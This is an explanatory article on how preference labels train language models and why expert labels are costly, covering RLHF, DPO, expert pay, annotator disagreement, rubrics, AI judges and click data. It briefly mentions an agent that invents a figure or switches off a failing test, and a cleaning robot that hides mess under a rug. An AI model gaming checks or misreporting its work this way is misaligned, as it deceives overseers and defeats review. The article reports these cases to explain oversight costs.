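# The cost of high-quality preference data and methods for learning reliable judgments from cheap data

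## How preference judgments train AI systems, and the problem of their quality

Preference learning trains an AI system on comparisons between outputs. A person or another AI model records which of two answers to the same request is better, and training then makes the system more likely to produce answers like the better ones. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots, use preference learning after first training the model to predict text from a very large collection of writing. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

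Developers use comparisons where they cannot write a rule for what they want. A computer can check a sum or run a program's tests. Nobody has a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone, but people can still rank two attempts. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

The weak point in training on preferences is the quality of the judgments. The most valuable ones come from experts, or from people who took the time to check and think, and are slow and expensive to collect. Quick guesses, crowd labels, clicks and verdicts from AI models are cheap and plentiful, but they are unreliable in various ways. How well cheap judgments can replace expensive ones depends partly on statistics and partly on what "better" means.

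### From one comparison to a trained model

In *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert gives the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One answer is that air molecules scatter the shorter, blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones, an effect called Rayleigh scattering. The other mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff" and ends by calling it basically just physics. An annotator picks the first. The record of that choice (the request, both answers and which one won) is a preference label. It doesn't include the annotator's reason or, usually, how much better the winner was. The winner may still be a bad answer, since both may be wrong and one merely less so.

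*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained a model named InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and gave them between four and nine answers to rank for each request. Ranking saves labour because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI then used these comparisons to train a reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, the score r of an answer to a given request.

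Scores and labels connect through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.4. The formula converts the difference of 1.1 into a probability of 0.75 that an annotator will prefer A. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same request.

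Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The loss for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that label. If the model gave A a probability of 0.75, the loss is 0.29 when the annotator chose A and 1.39 when the annotator chose B. Less probable labels cause larger corrections, so a label for A pushes the score difference up by an amount proportional to 0.25, while a label for B pushes it down by an amount proportional to 0.75. If A is truly better but a quarter of annotators choose B on pairs like this one, these corrections cancel out on average at a score difference of 1.1, and the reward model learns to predict the mistaken labels along with the correct ones.

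Once trained, it can score answers that no person has read. In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it maximizes is

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets how heavily to penalize it. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it learned from.

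Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a route that needs no separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. The best possible model takes each answer's probability under the starting model, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Run backwards, this expresses the score through the model's own probabilities:

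r = β × log(new probability / starting probability) + a constant

The constant is the same for both answers to a request, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between their scores. The probability of a label then depends only on the language model's probabilities before and after training, so one can train the model directly on the labels. For instance, if β = 0.5 and training has tripled the probability of answer A and divided the probability of answer B by three, the implied score difference is 1.1, which again gives a 0.75 chance that an annotator prefers A.

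DPO is cheaper and simpler to run. Lambert's *Lecture 6* reports that open models such as Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 used it in 2025, and that most DPO training now relies on labels from a strong AI model. Lambert generally regards DPO as a way to get a good model, but not the best one. Using DPO instead of a reward model does little to change the problem of label quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes DPO as the same Bradley–Terry fit with the scores written in another form, so a mistaken label introduces errors directly into the language model rather than through a reward model.

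### The judgment one would like to have

Comparing the two answers about the sky takes seconds. Another pair, which Liu and colleagues take from a public dataset named PRISM, takes a little more work. Asked who the South African president is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source. The label correctly favours the second reply. But an annotator who neither knew the answer nor looked it up could have picked that reply for its length or careful tone, and the label would be the same. Checking the answers to a request about the security of a large piece of software might take days.

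The *target judgment* is the judgment that training should reproduce. It can be the judgment of an expert in the subject, or of an ordinary person who has had enough time to think and the means to look things up. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) explains that a quick answer tends to miss both because people rely on fast, biased intuition, lack specialist knowledge, and cannot think through a complicated question on the spot. The paper's ideal is the answer a person would give without these limits, with all the knowledge in the world and unlimited time, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Nobody can collect that answer, so a working definition has to use something like "this person, after an hour with a search engine", and the designer must choose how much time to allow.

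An expert and a thoughtful layperson can disagree for a good reason. Whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice depends on medicine and law, and a layperson who spends an afternoon on the question may end up confidently wrong. But in the same paper's example of a holiday adviser choosing between Alaska and Bali, expertise is only part of what matters. A travel agent may know that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and that expedited service takes two weeks, but only the traveller knows whether she would rather be too hot or too cold. Annotators can also have the wrong kind of expertise. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of disagreement among annotators, cites research in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators, and there the community members seem to be the better authority, whatever their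 credentials.

The right form of target depends on whether a request is about facts or about what somebody wants, and most requests mix the two. The InstructGPT contractors also had to guess what requests meant, because other people had written them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time.

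### Why a cheap label can disagree with the target

A tired annotator who sees the same pair of answers twice may choose A the first time and B the second. Such *random errors* are common. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time. Random errors are independent from one label to the next, so combining labels reduces their effect. If each annotator has a 75% chance of choosing the better answer, the majority of five annotators is right about 90% of the time.

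Other mistakes, known as *systematic bias*, push labels in the same direction. Suppose annotators in a hurry favour the longer of two answers, and on some pair the longer one contains a factual error that takes ten minutes to find. If 60% of them choose it, a single label is right 40% of the time and the majority of five only 32% of the time. A reward model trained on such pairs learns to score the longer answer about 0.4 higher than the correct one, and more labels only make that estimate more precise. Systematic bias also makes annotators agree with one another, so agreement is a poor guide to correctness.

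Some disagreements are *legitimate differences of opinion*, in which nobody has made a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers to the request "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Some people prefer the list and others the short reply, and they would still do so after an hour's reflection. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* expects such differences between individuals and between cultures to persist even at reflective equilibrium.

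Zhang and colleagues examined two preference datasets with several annotators per pair. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other, not counting cases where everyone had only a slight preference or none. Over 75% of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or an ambiguous request. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% of disagreements in the first dataset and 24% in the second. These shares are rough, because the researchers sorted the cases by hand and agreed only moderately with each other on the causes. Even so, they cast doubt on the usual practice of taking the majority label and discarding the rest as noise. A reward model trained that way also tends to overstate preferences. On pairs that most annotators in the second dataset had called a tie, it still gave the answer it scored higher an average probability of 0.67, compared with 0.75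 on pairs where the annotators clearly agreed.

A single label does not show whether it reflects random error, systematic bias or a difference in taste. Asking the same person again exposes random error. Systematic bias persists when the question is repeated, but not when the person checks the facts or an expert steps in. A difference in taste remains in both cases. The agreement rate that papers usually report does not separate these causes. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every disagreement came from an independent error, each contractor would be right about 84% of the time. If they shared a bias, the true figure could be much lower, and if they merely differed in taste, it could be higher.

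Matters of taste also require a decision about whose preferences to estimate, which more data cannot settle. Liu and colleagues ask whether the target should be an average preference, a subgroup's preference, or one individual's. Other people's tastes are misleading evidence about what an individual prefers, but they are exactly what is needed to estimate a population average.

### The problem as one of cost

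*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) calls this general difficulty *scalable oversight*. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The goal is to maximize how happy the user would be after "a few hours looking at the result in detail". Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so training has to use quicker signals, such as whether the user seems pleased or whether dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that sweeps the mess under the rug does well on both. The paper proposes spending a limited oversight budget on a small number of thorough evaluations, combining them with frequent quick signals, and learning the conditions under which the quick signals predict the thorough evaluations.

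*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) treats scalable oversight as a quantitative problem of making good supervision cheaper. The term has since gained a second meaning. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes theoretical work that models a person's true preferences as a function that is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI, and tries to let the person verify the AI's answer. The paper criticizes this work for neglecting how the model learns the right function, which is the step where labels matter.

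In symbols, let an item x be a request with two answers, A and B. The target judgment t(x) equals 1 if A is better and 0 if B is, and costs C to obtain. Sources numbered 1 to J (people, groups, AI models or logs of behaviour) supply cheap judgments on the same items at prices c_1 to c_J, all far below C. With a budget M, one buys n target judgments and m_j labels from each source j, subject to

n·C + m_1·c_1 + … + m_J·c_J ≤ M

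and uses everything bought to build a predictor f. The aim is to make f(x) differ from t(x) as rarely as possible on new items. Where the target belongs to a group whose members legitimately differ, t(x) becomes the share of them who prefer A, and f has to predict that share.

In Mallen and Belrose's main experiments, a target judgment costs ten times as much as a cheap one. At prices of 1 and 0.1, a budget of 200 buys 200 target judgments, 2,000 cheap ones, or a mix such as 100 target and 1,000 cheap. The best choice depends on how the cheap sources err, but buying no target judgments is risky no matter how many cheap ones the budget allows. If 60% of annotators choose the longer answer, it may be better, or the annotators may simply like length. Telling these apart requires either an assumption about the annotators or a *trusted set*, a small collection of items with target judgments. For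 the hardest requests, where even an expert with ample time judges badly, there may be no reliable judgment to put in the trusted set at any price.

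## Why expert and deliberated judgments are expensive

The cost C of a target judgment is mostly the cost of people's time. Suppose a buyer wants k people to spend t minutes each on a comparison, at w dollars an hour. Recruiting and training these people, checking their work and settling their disagreements add a fraction h to the wages. If the buyer then throws away a fraction d of the comparisons, the price of each usable one is

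C = k × (t/60) × w × (1 + h) / (1 − d)

Suppose, for illustration, that an expert earns $150 an hour and spends 20 minutes on a comparison. That judgment costs $50. Having three experts judge each comparison raises the cost to $150, and 30% overhead raises it to $195, so 10,000 comparisons cost $1.95 million. If the buyer throws out one in ten, each usable comparison costs about $217.

A general annotator who is paid $15 an hour and decides in two minutes costs 50 cents per judgment. With the same panel of three and the same overhead, the comparison costs $1.95, a hundredth of the expert price. Pay and time each account for a factor of ten. Deliberation is expensive even without expertise. Three laypeople who each get 20 minutes to look things up cost $19.50 per comparison.

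### How long a judgment takes

Published times for expert comparisons range from about two minutes to more than an hour. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers to judge AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counter-arguments to a brief. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes. In half of the pairs, one answer was at least about 600 words longer than the other, and the extra words alone would take over two minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Each lawyer saw every answer in two comparisons and could read it faster the second time, but many lawyers probably skimmed.

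GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on work from 44 occupations, is at the slow end. Experts compared finished products such as spreadsheets and slide decks, and sometimes had to consult as many as 17 reference files. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report in *GDPval* that one comparison took over an hour on average. Each model produced three outputs per task, and three experts graded each output, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model over 220 tasks. At the illustrative $150 an hour and one hour per comparison, testing each model costs nearly $300,000 in wages.

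Checking an AI system's work tends to take longer as the system becomes able to do more. The GDPval tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and some take weeks. An AI agent that works for hours also leaves a transcript of the commands it ran and the files it changed. An expert who looks only at the finished product may miss that the agent invented a figure or switched off a failing test, but reading the transcript as well takes more of the expert's paid time.

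### What an hour of expertise costs

OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in PYMNTS's *Your Daily Life Is Now a Data Product*. The same PYMNTS article reports that Handshake AI, which recruits people for AI training work, paid general contributors on one project at least $50 an hour.

Advertised rates go higher. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported listings at $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), from the job board AITraining.jobs, showed a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates on 5 December 2026. Pay depends as much on the platform as on the profession. *The AI Training Rate Card*, also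 from AITraining.jobs, showed median rates ranging from $37 an hour on one platform to $180 on another for medicine and nursing, and from $20 to $141 for law.

Job boards list the hourly rates recruiters offer, but not what contractors were actually paid or how many hours of work they will get. Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times report. That averages about $133 per contractor per day, which is less than OpenAI paid its bankers for an hour.

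General annotators earn far less than experts. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a trainer at a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI who started on $15 an hour, then just above the British minimum wage. Pay also depends heavily on where people live. A researcher who interviewed data workers wrote for the Australian research centre ADM+S that highly qualified specialists in rich countries earn A$400 to A$800 an hour, while most of the workers interviewed did general tasks for as little as A$6 a day.

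Experts' time has no standard price, even within one profession. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) valued clinicians' time at $100 an hour. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project led by the Chinese company Ant Group, valued physicians' time at $24 an hour. Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers from large law firms at $1,000 an hour, although many of them worked for free, and that of lawyers who came through a data company at $125.

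### Panels, checking and waste

Buyers usually want more than one expert per item, but they don't always need three. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), two physicians independently rated most items, and the study used another physician only when the two ratings produced no majority. When there are only two possible answers, a third vote can't overturn two that agree, so this procedure gives the same result as a full panel of three. If two experts agree 70% of the time, it needs 2.3 judgments per item on average, which lowers the illustrative $195 to about $150.

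Some of the experts' time goes to screening, training and review, which produce no labels. OpenAI required the GDPval experts to have at least four years' experience in their occupation and to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Other experts reviewed each task five times on average before it entered the test.

Some of the work experts are paid for is never used. Shah and colleagues had 20 clinicians write *rubrics*, lists of criteria with points attached, for judging AI-written medical notes. The clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics over five months. Just over half passed a quality check, and the researchers used 1,646. The paper reports a cost of $29.50 per accepted rubric, but the 919 hours of work cost about $56 per rubric used.

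Lambert describes similar waste in commercial contracts for preference labels. A small contract might cost around $500,000 and deliver weekly batches for six weeks. The buyer and vendor spend the first weeks working out the instructions, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. $500,000 buys about 2,560 comparisons at $195 each. If a quarter of them are unusable, each usable comparison costs $260.

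Timing adds to the cost because preference labels go out of date. Lambert explains that labels work best when the answers come from the model in training or a close relative, since different models write in different ways and make different mistakes. An expert's verdict on two answers from last year's model may be correct and still do little to improve the current model. Vendors schedule experts in fields like mathematics and coding weeks ahead, so a developer who isn't ready for the labels can't easily postpone them and may end up paying for comparisons between answers from a model it has little confidence in.

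Vendors' standard contracts also often forbid buyers from releasing the data publicly. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have published all their human preference data and the methods they used to collect it. Developers who want similar judgments therefore often have to buy their own.

The supply of suitable people is limited, and it shrinks as models improve because fewer people can spot the remaining mistakes. The head of one AI startup recalled that "middle-school-level data" had once been good enough, but that his company had since needed high-school, college and finally expert-level data (Goldman, 2024, *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring*). The market has responded, and by October 2026 experts made up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to PYMNTS. But many of these experts have another profession, and employers such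 as hospitals and law firms compete for their time.

### What the money buys

If expertise made labels reliable, we might expect experts to agree with each other. The largest public body of evidence on this comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how AI models handle health questions. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop the test's 5,000 conversations. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by physicians on whether an answer met a particular criterion. The table shows their result alongside three others.

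| Source | Experts | Published effort | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | 186 of the HealthBench physicians | 60,896 yes-or-no judgments | No disagreement on 77.5% of cases, usually with two physicians each |
| Lyu and colleagues | 111 physicians | 632 hours, $15,173 | All three physicians chose the same answer on 55.2% of pairs |
| Yang and colleagues | 51 lawyers | 242 hours, valued at $48,500 | 66.2% of choices matched the majority of the other lawyers |
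| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professionals in 44 occupations | Over an hour per comparison | 71% between experts |

The percentages measure different things. In the *ClinAlign* data, the physicians split two to one whenever they weren't unanimous, so any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. The lawyers mostly saw different versions of the answers, which probably lowered their percentage. HealthBench looks better partly because physicians said yes 77% of the time. Two people who said yes that often at random would agree on about 65% of cases.

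When comparing answers, the experts thus agreed around 70% of the time, about as often as the InstructGPT contractors (72.6%), whom OpenAI hired as generalists. The experts had harder material, so they may well have been better judges. But a buyer can't count on experts agreeing more often than other annotators, and will usually need several experts per item.

Replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would do little to reduce disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in the HealthBench verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the case, how the individual physician reacted to it, and chance. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about borderline ones. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of disagreement,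 while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Writing clearer questions is much cheaper than hiring more physicians, but missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

There is better evidence that physicians judge *differently* from laypeople. A direct test is to have both groups label the same pairs, as in the MultiPref dataset. Lyu and colleagues came close by having three physicians each relabel 7,034 medical comparisons from public datasets, where the original labels mostly reflected ordinary users' judgments. The physicians agreed with the original labels 60% to 64% of the time and with each other about 70% of the time. They seem to share a standard that ordinary users don't, but the gap is modest, and some of the agreement could come from mistakes that physicians share because they were trained alike.

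Yang and colleagues' experiment suggests that experts may share the mistake of favoring longer answers. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal work at three levels of quality. The lawyers preferred the higher-level answer 66.9% of the time, but it was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. The researchers then rewrote the weaker answers to be longer than the best ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 pairs again. Their preference for the supposedly better answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

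A simple model separates the two influences. Suppose quality adds Q percentage points to an even split, and length adds L points when the better answer is longer and subtracts L when it is shorter:

50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7

The solution is Q = 7.0 and L = 13.3, so about two thirds of the original advantage was associated with length. This may not all be bias, because longer answers may contain more useful analysis and the rewriting may have improved the weaker answers in other ways. An answer also counted as "better" only because the researchers had asked the model for better work. But if lawyers do favour length regardless of content, a panel of three lawyers has the same bias as one.

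These lawyers had a median of ten years' experience but typically spent under two minutes on each comparison. Expertise helps most with errors that take knowledge to recognize, but experts also need enough time to find them. If an expert paid $150 an hour only skims, the buyer may get a quick label at a higher price. How much a person knows is a separate question from how much their fast and slow judgments differ.

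### Reusing expert time through rubrics

A comparison applies to only two answers. A rubric applies to every answer to the same request, so an expert can write it once and leave the scoring to an AI model. In the system that Shah and colleagues used, each criterion i has a weight w_i, and an AI scorer gives a number s_i between 0 and 1 for how well a note meets it. The note's score is

S = 100 × (sum of w_i × s_i) / (sum of w_i)

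A note that fully meets a criterion of weight 3 and half meets one of weight 1 scores 87.5 out of 100. Scoring two answers with a rubric and preferring the higher-scoring one produces a preference label.

Writing a rubric usually takes longer than making a choice. *LexRubric* (2026), a collection of 872 legal tasks, had three experts work in turn on each task's reference answer and rubric, which cost about $154,000 in total, or $177 per task. *PLawBench* (2026), a Chinese legal test, used 39 legal experts, who averaged three hours per item. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, physicians needed 8 to 16 hours to write each case and another 2 to 4 to review it. At $177, a rubric costs about as much as a single comparison in the illustrative example, so it pays for itself quickly if people reuse it and the AI scorer applies it correctly.

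Shah and colleagues offer the most detailed evidence that this can work. For each of 823 medical encounters, two clinicians separately compared three to five AI-written notes, marked the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric. The AI scorer then applied the rubric three times to each of these two notes. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score beat the worst note's highest. They then used the rubrics to score ten notes per encounter from each of seven versions of the note-writing system, or 57,610 notes in total. The clinicians' time therefore cost about $1.60 per note, and each new version scored lowers that figure.

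This check protects against rubrics that fail to express what their author thinks. It doesn't show that the author is right, and a rubric that separates the best note from the worst may still fail to separate two notes of similar quality. Canvas Medical, which makes the system, funded the work.

Rubrics did much worse in Yang and colleagues' experiment. When lawyers scored answers against expert-written rubrics, the higher-quality answer ranked higher only 54.2% of the time (counting ties as half), versus 66.9% for direct comparisons. Scoring also took longer, at a median of 4.7 minutes per answer. About three quarters of the time, lawyers gave answers of different quality the same points on an individual criterion. Experienced lawyers may recognize good work even if they can't list in advance what makes it good. But quality and length were almost inseparable in this test, so a rubric that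 correctly ignored length would have been at a disadvantage. The contrast with the clinicians' results is a reason to test each rubric against its author's own choices before relying on it.

AI models can also help write rubrics. In the *ClinAlign* project, GPT-5.1 drafted criteria from the physicians' majority choice on each pair. One physician then corrected the draft and a second checked the corrections. Three quarters of the rubrics needed only one such round. The total cost comes to about $2.16 per item, partly because pay was low and partly because each item took little more than five minutes of physician time. The work may have gone quickly because the drafts were good, or because busy physicians overlooked what the drafts left out.

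Lyu and colleagues extended this work by condensing the rubrics into 119 general principles, such as telling a user plainly what a chatbot can't establish without an examination. GPT-5.1 used the principles to write rubrics for 16,872 more questions without a physician working on each one. Training a small model on only the 7,034 physician-checked items raised its score on the hardest part of HealthBench from 5.2% to 22.9%. That is a large gain for $15,173, but HealthBench also grades answers by rubric, so part of the gain may come from practice at covering the kinds of points that rubrics reward.

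AI can also grade in place of experts. An automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, although OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute. Shah and colleagues had an AI model write rubrics unaided, at two cents each. On the first four versions of the note-writing system, rubrics by two clinicians put roughly 74% to 79% of pairs of notes in the same order, excluding ties. An AI-written rubric and a clinician's did so for only 67% to 72%.

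On the last three versions, the AI-written rubrics caught up, with 71% to 73% agreement compared with 69% to 72% between clinicians. This was partly because the clinicians' rubrics agreed less than before. The notes had improved so much that the median score had risen from about 84% to 95%, and the old criteria barely distinguished one good note from another. Rubrics therefore also become less useful over time, though more slowly than comparisons, and experts may need to write harder criteria to tell the better notes apart.

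## The cheap sources and how each one errs

Most cheap preference labels come from crowd workers, AI judges, or the recorded behaviour of people using a product. A label can cost from almost nothing to about a dollar, and each source has its own typical errors.

### Crowd workers

Crowd workers on platforms such as Prolific or Amazon's Mechanical Turk compare two answers, often on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) paid Prolific participants $14 an hour for sessions of about 30 minutes. The 87 people who passed the quality checks supplied 821 usable judgments at about 74 cents each, although they spent part of the session on other tasks.

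Ten of the participants came back three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, with a rate of 74% where they had originally called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. If each choice independently matches a participant's usual preference with probability p, she repeats herself with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. Under this assumption, one label in five differs from the participant's own usual preference. The sample is small, though, and the true repeat rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 79%.

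A worker can also be consistent and wrong. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), crowd workers compared answers for accuracy. On the Elo scale, which is the Bradley–Terry model in different units, short answers with several major factual errors scored 955 and short correct answers scored 963, which means the correct answer wins about 51% of the time. Experts caught more of the errors, but when judging helpfulness they preferred longer answers more strongly than the crowd did, much like the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

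A false claim in a confident tone looks just like a true one to someone who can't check the facts. Workers may also not be trying very hard. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) reports that Mechanical Turk workers labelling text had an agreement score of just 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts scored 0.85, but only after they had discussed and reconciled their differences.

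### MultiPref: crowd workers and experts on the same comparisons

MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six AI models. Two experts screened for knowledge of the subject and two crowd workers labelled each comparison. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports that 227 people took part. The annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred one answer, which answer was more helpful, truthful and harmless, and why.

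*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared experts' labels with crowd workers' labels. The two experts on a comparison gave different labels 50.1% of the time, counting a tie as a separate label. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons where both pairs, the experts and the crowd workers, agreed internally. The experts' label differed from the crowd workers' on 23.6% of these. They named opposite winners on 9.2%, and only one pair called a tie on the other 14.4%.

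The 9.2% sounds like a measure of what expertise adds, but chance alone could produce it. Imagine four interchangeable annotators, each with an 80% chance of choosing the answer that most people prefer. Split them into two pairs at random and keep only the comparisons on which both pairs are unanimous. The pairs will still name opposite winners 11% of the time:

2 × 0.8² × 0.2² / (0.8² + 0.2²)² = 0.11

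Jha's second dataset, MT-Bench, supports the same conclusion. On comparisons where the benchmark's own authors all agreed and the recruited experts all agreed, the two groups preferred opposite responses 8.5% of the time.

Other results do suggest a small but real difference between expert and crowd labels. Replacing expert labels with crowd labels changed the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points and left their ranking the same. Jha estimates that if ten models were spread over the same range, there would be an 86% chance of at least two swapping places. Experts and crowd workers also disagreed no more often about closely matched models than about models of very different quality, so buying expert labels only for close contests wouldn't remove the disagreement.

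Much of the disagreement in MultiPref has little to do with knowledge. Zhang and colleagues found that length played a part in 38% of the diverging cases they examined, formatting in 20%, and differences in how the responses refused a request in another 20%. Expertise in chemistry or law doesn't help someone decide whether a refusal should be brief or apologetic. MultiPref is therefore weak evidence about technical work, where experts may see mistakes that non-experts miss.

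Annotators also varied in quality. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated how reliable each one was and found that most were reliable, but a sizeable minority gave labels that deserved less weight. Some of them may have been careless, and others may just have had unusual tastes.

### AI judges

An AI judge receives a request, two answers and some instructions, then chooses between the answers, sometimes adding a score or an explanation. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of AI judges' choices as labels for training chatbots to a 2022 project that combined AI labels for harmlessness with human labels for helpfulness.

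AI judges are attractive mainly because they are fast and cheap. Jha ran three of them on a single workstation, and each made 5,000 judgments in 49 to 122 minutes, roughly one per second. A person who takes two minutes per comparison would need 167 hours for the same number. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* put AI labelling at 100 to 1,000 times cheaper than human labelling in 2024. At that ratio, a label that costs 50 cents from a person would cost 0.05 to 0.5 cents from an AI.

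AI judges often do better than crowd workers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared labels from both with those of the human coders of 14 published papers. The AI models agreed with the coders more closely than the crowd did in 11 of the 14. Average agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance, was 0.33 for the AI models and 0.20 for the crowd. Both numbers are low, so the result is better evidence that AI labels can replace crowd labels than that they can replace careful ones.

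A fair test must also allow for noise in the expert labels. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts comparing AI-written research reports agreed with each other 71.4% of the time, and an AI system trained on their choices predicted them 65.7% of the time. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound. But if the experts' errors are independent, that level of agreement implies that each expert gives the target judgment about 83% of the time, so a judge that always gave it would match an expert at the same rate. There may therefore be more room for improvement than the 71.4% figure implies.

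AI judges do worse when the right answer depends on an individual's wishes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared pairs of answers to their own past questions, one written with access to facts about them and one without. An AI judge given the same facts predicted their clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, close to the accuracy of always guessing the more popular option. It chose the personalized answer much more often than the participants did. A small model trained on other participants' choices reached 72.8%, which means much of the judge's error was a correctable bias towards personalization.

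*Order of presentation* is one of the easiest biases to measure, since one can swap the two answers and ask the judge again. Jha did this with 2,500 MultiPref comparisons per judge. The agreement figures below cover only comparisons where the judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

| AI judge | Agreed with experts | Agreed with crowd | Reversed its choice after a swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
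| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 23.7% |

These are small models, and stronger ones may be steadier. Small changes in procedure also had large effects. When Jha asked one judge to give its verdict as a bare digit instead of in a structured format, it gave the same label only 47.2% of the time. A minimum safeguard is to show the judge each pair in both orders and count a reversed verdict as a tie.

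All three judges agreed more with the crowd than with the experts. Noise in the judges, which Jha first suspected, does not fit the results, because it would have given the steadiest judge the largest gap, and that judge had the smallest. Developers may train these models on crowd workers' preferences, which would explain the closer agreement with the crowd, but nobody outside the companies has the training records needed to check.

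AI judges can also favour long answers, confident answers and text like their own. This last bias, known as *self-preference*, is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may be better. A cleaner test uses pairs where experts preferred another model's answer to the judge's own, and checks whether the judge picks its own answer more often than unrelated judges do. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges tend to pick a clear winner even on requests that divide people, and that they penalize a model for asking what an ambiguous request means or for declining an unsafe one.

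### What users do

Products record user behaviour at almost no extra cost. A chatbot company can log which answer a user copied, whether the user asked the same question again, and who pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Forums and social networks have likes and upvotes.

One advantage of these signals over crowd labels is that users sometimes find out how good an answer was. A programmer who runs the suggested code learns within a minute whether it works. A user who asks for tax advice may give a thumbs-up months before learning whether the advice was right, in which case the rating measures only how good the answer seemed.

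Clicks depend heavily on position. Suppose everyone reads the first of two answers and 40% of people go on to read the second. If the first appeals to 30% of its readers and the second to 50%, the first gets clicks from 30% of users and the second from only 20%. The worse answer gets more clicks, and collecting data from more users won't correct this. Showing the answers in random order removes the advantage on average. Upvotes have a similar problem, since a site that lists popular answers first gives early favourites more readers and therefore more votes. Organized groups can also manipulate the count.

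Thumbs ratings come only from people who bother to press the button. If 90% of users are happy with an answer, but only 1% of the happy users rate it, compared with 6% of the unhappy ones, then only 60% of the ratings will be positive. The distortion matters less if it is the same for every answer, but a rude answer probably provokes more ratings than a subtly wrong one.

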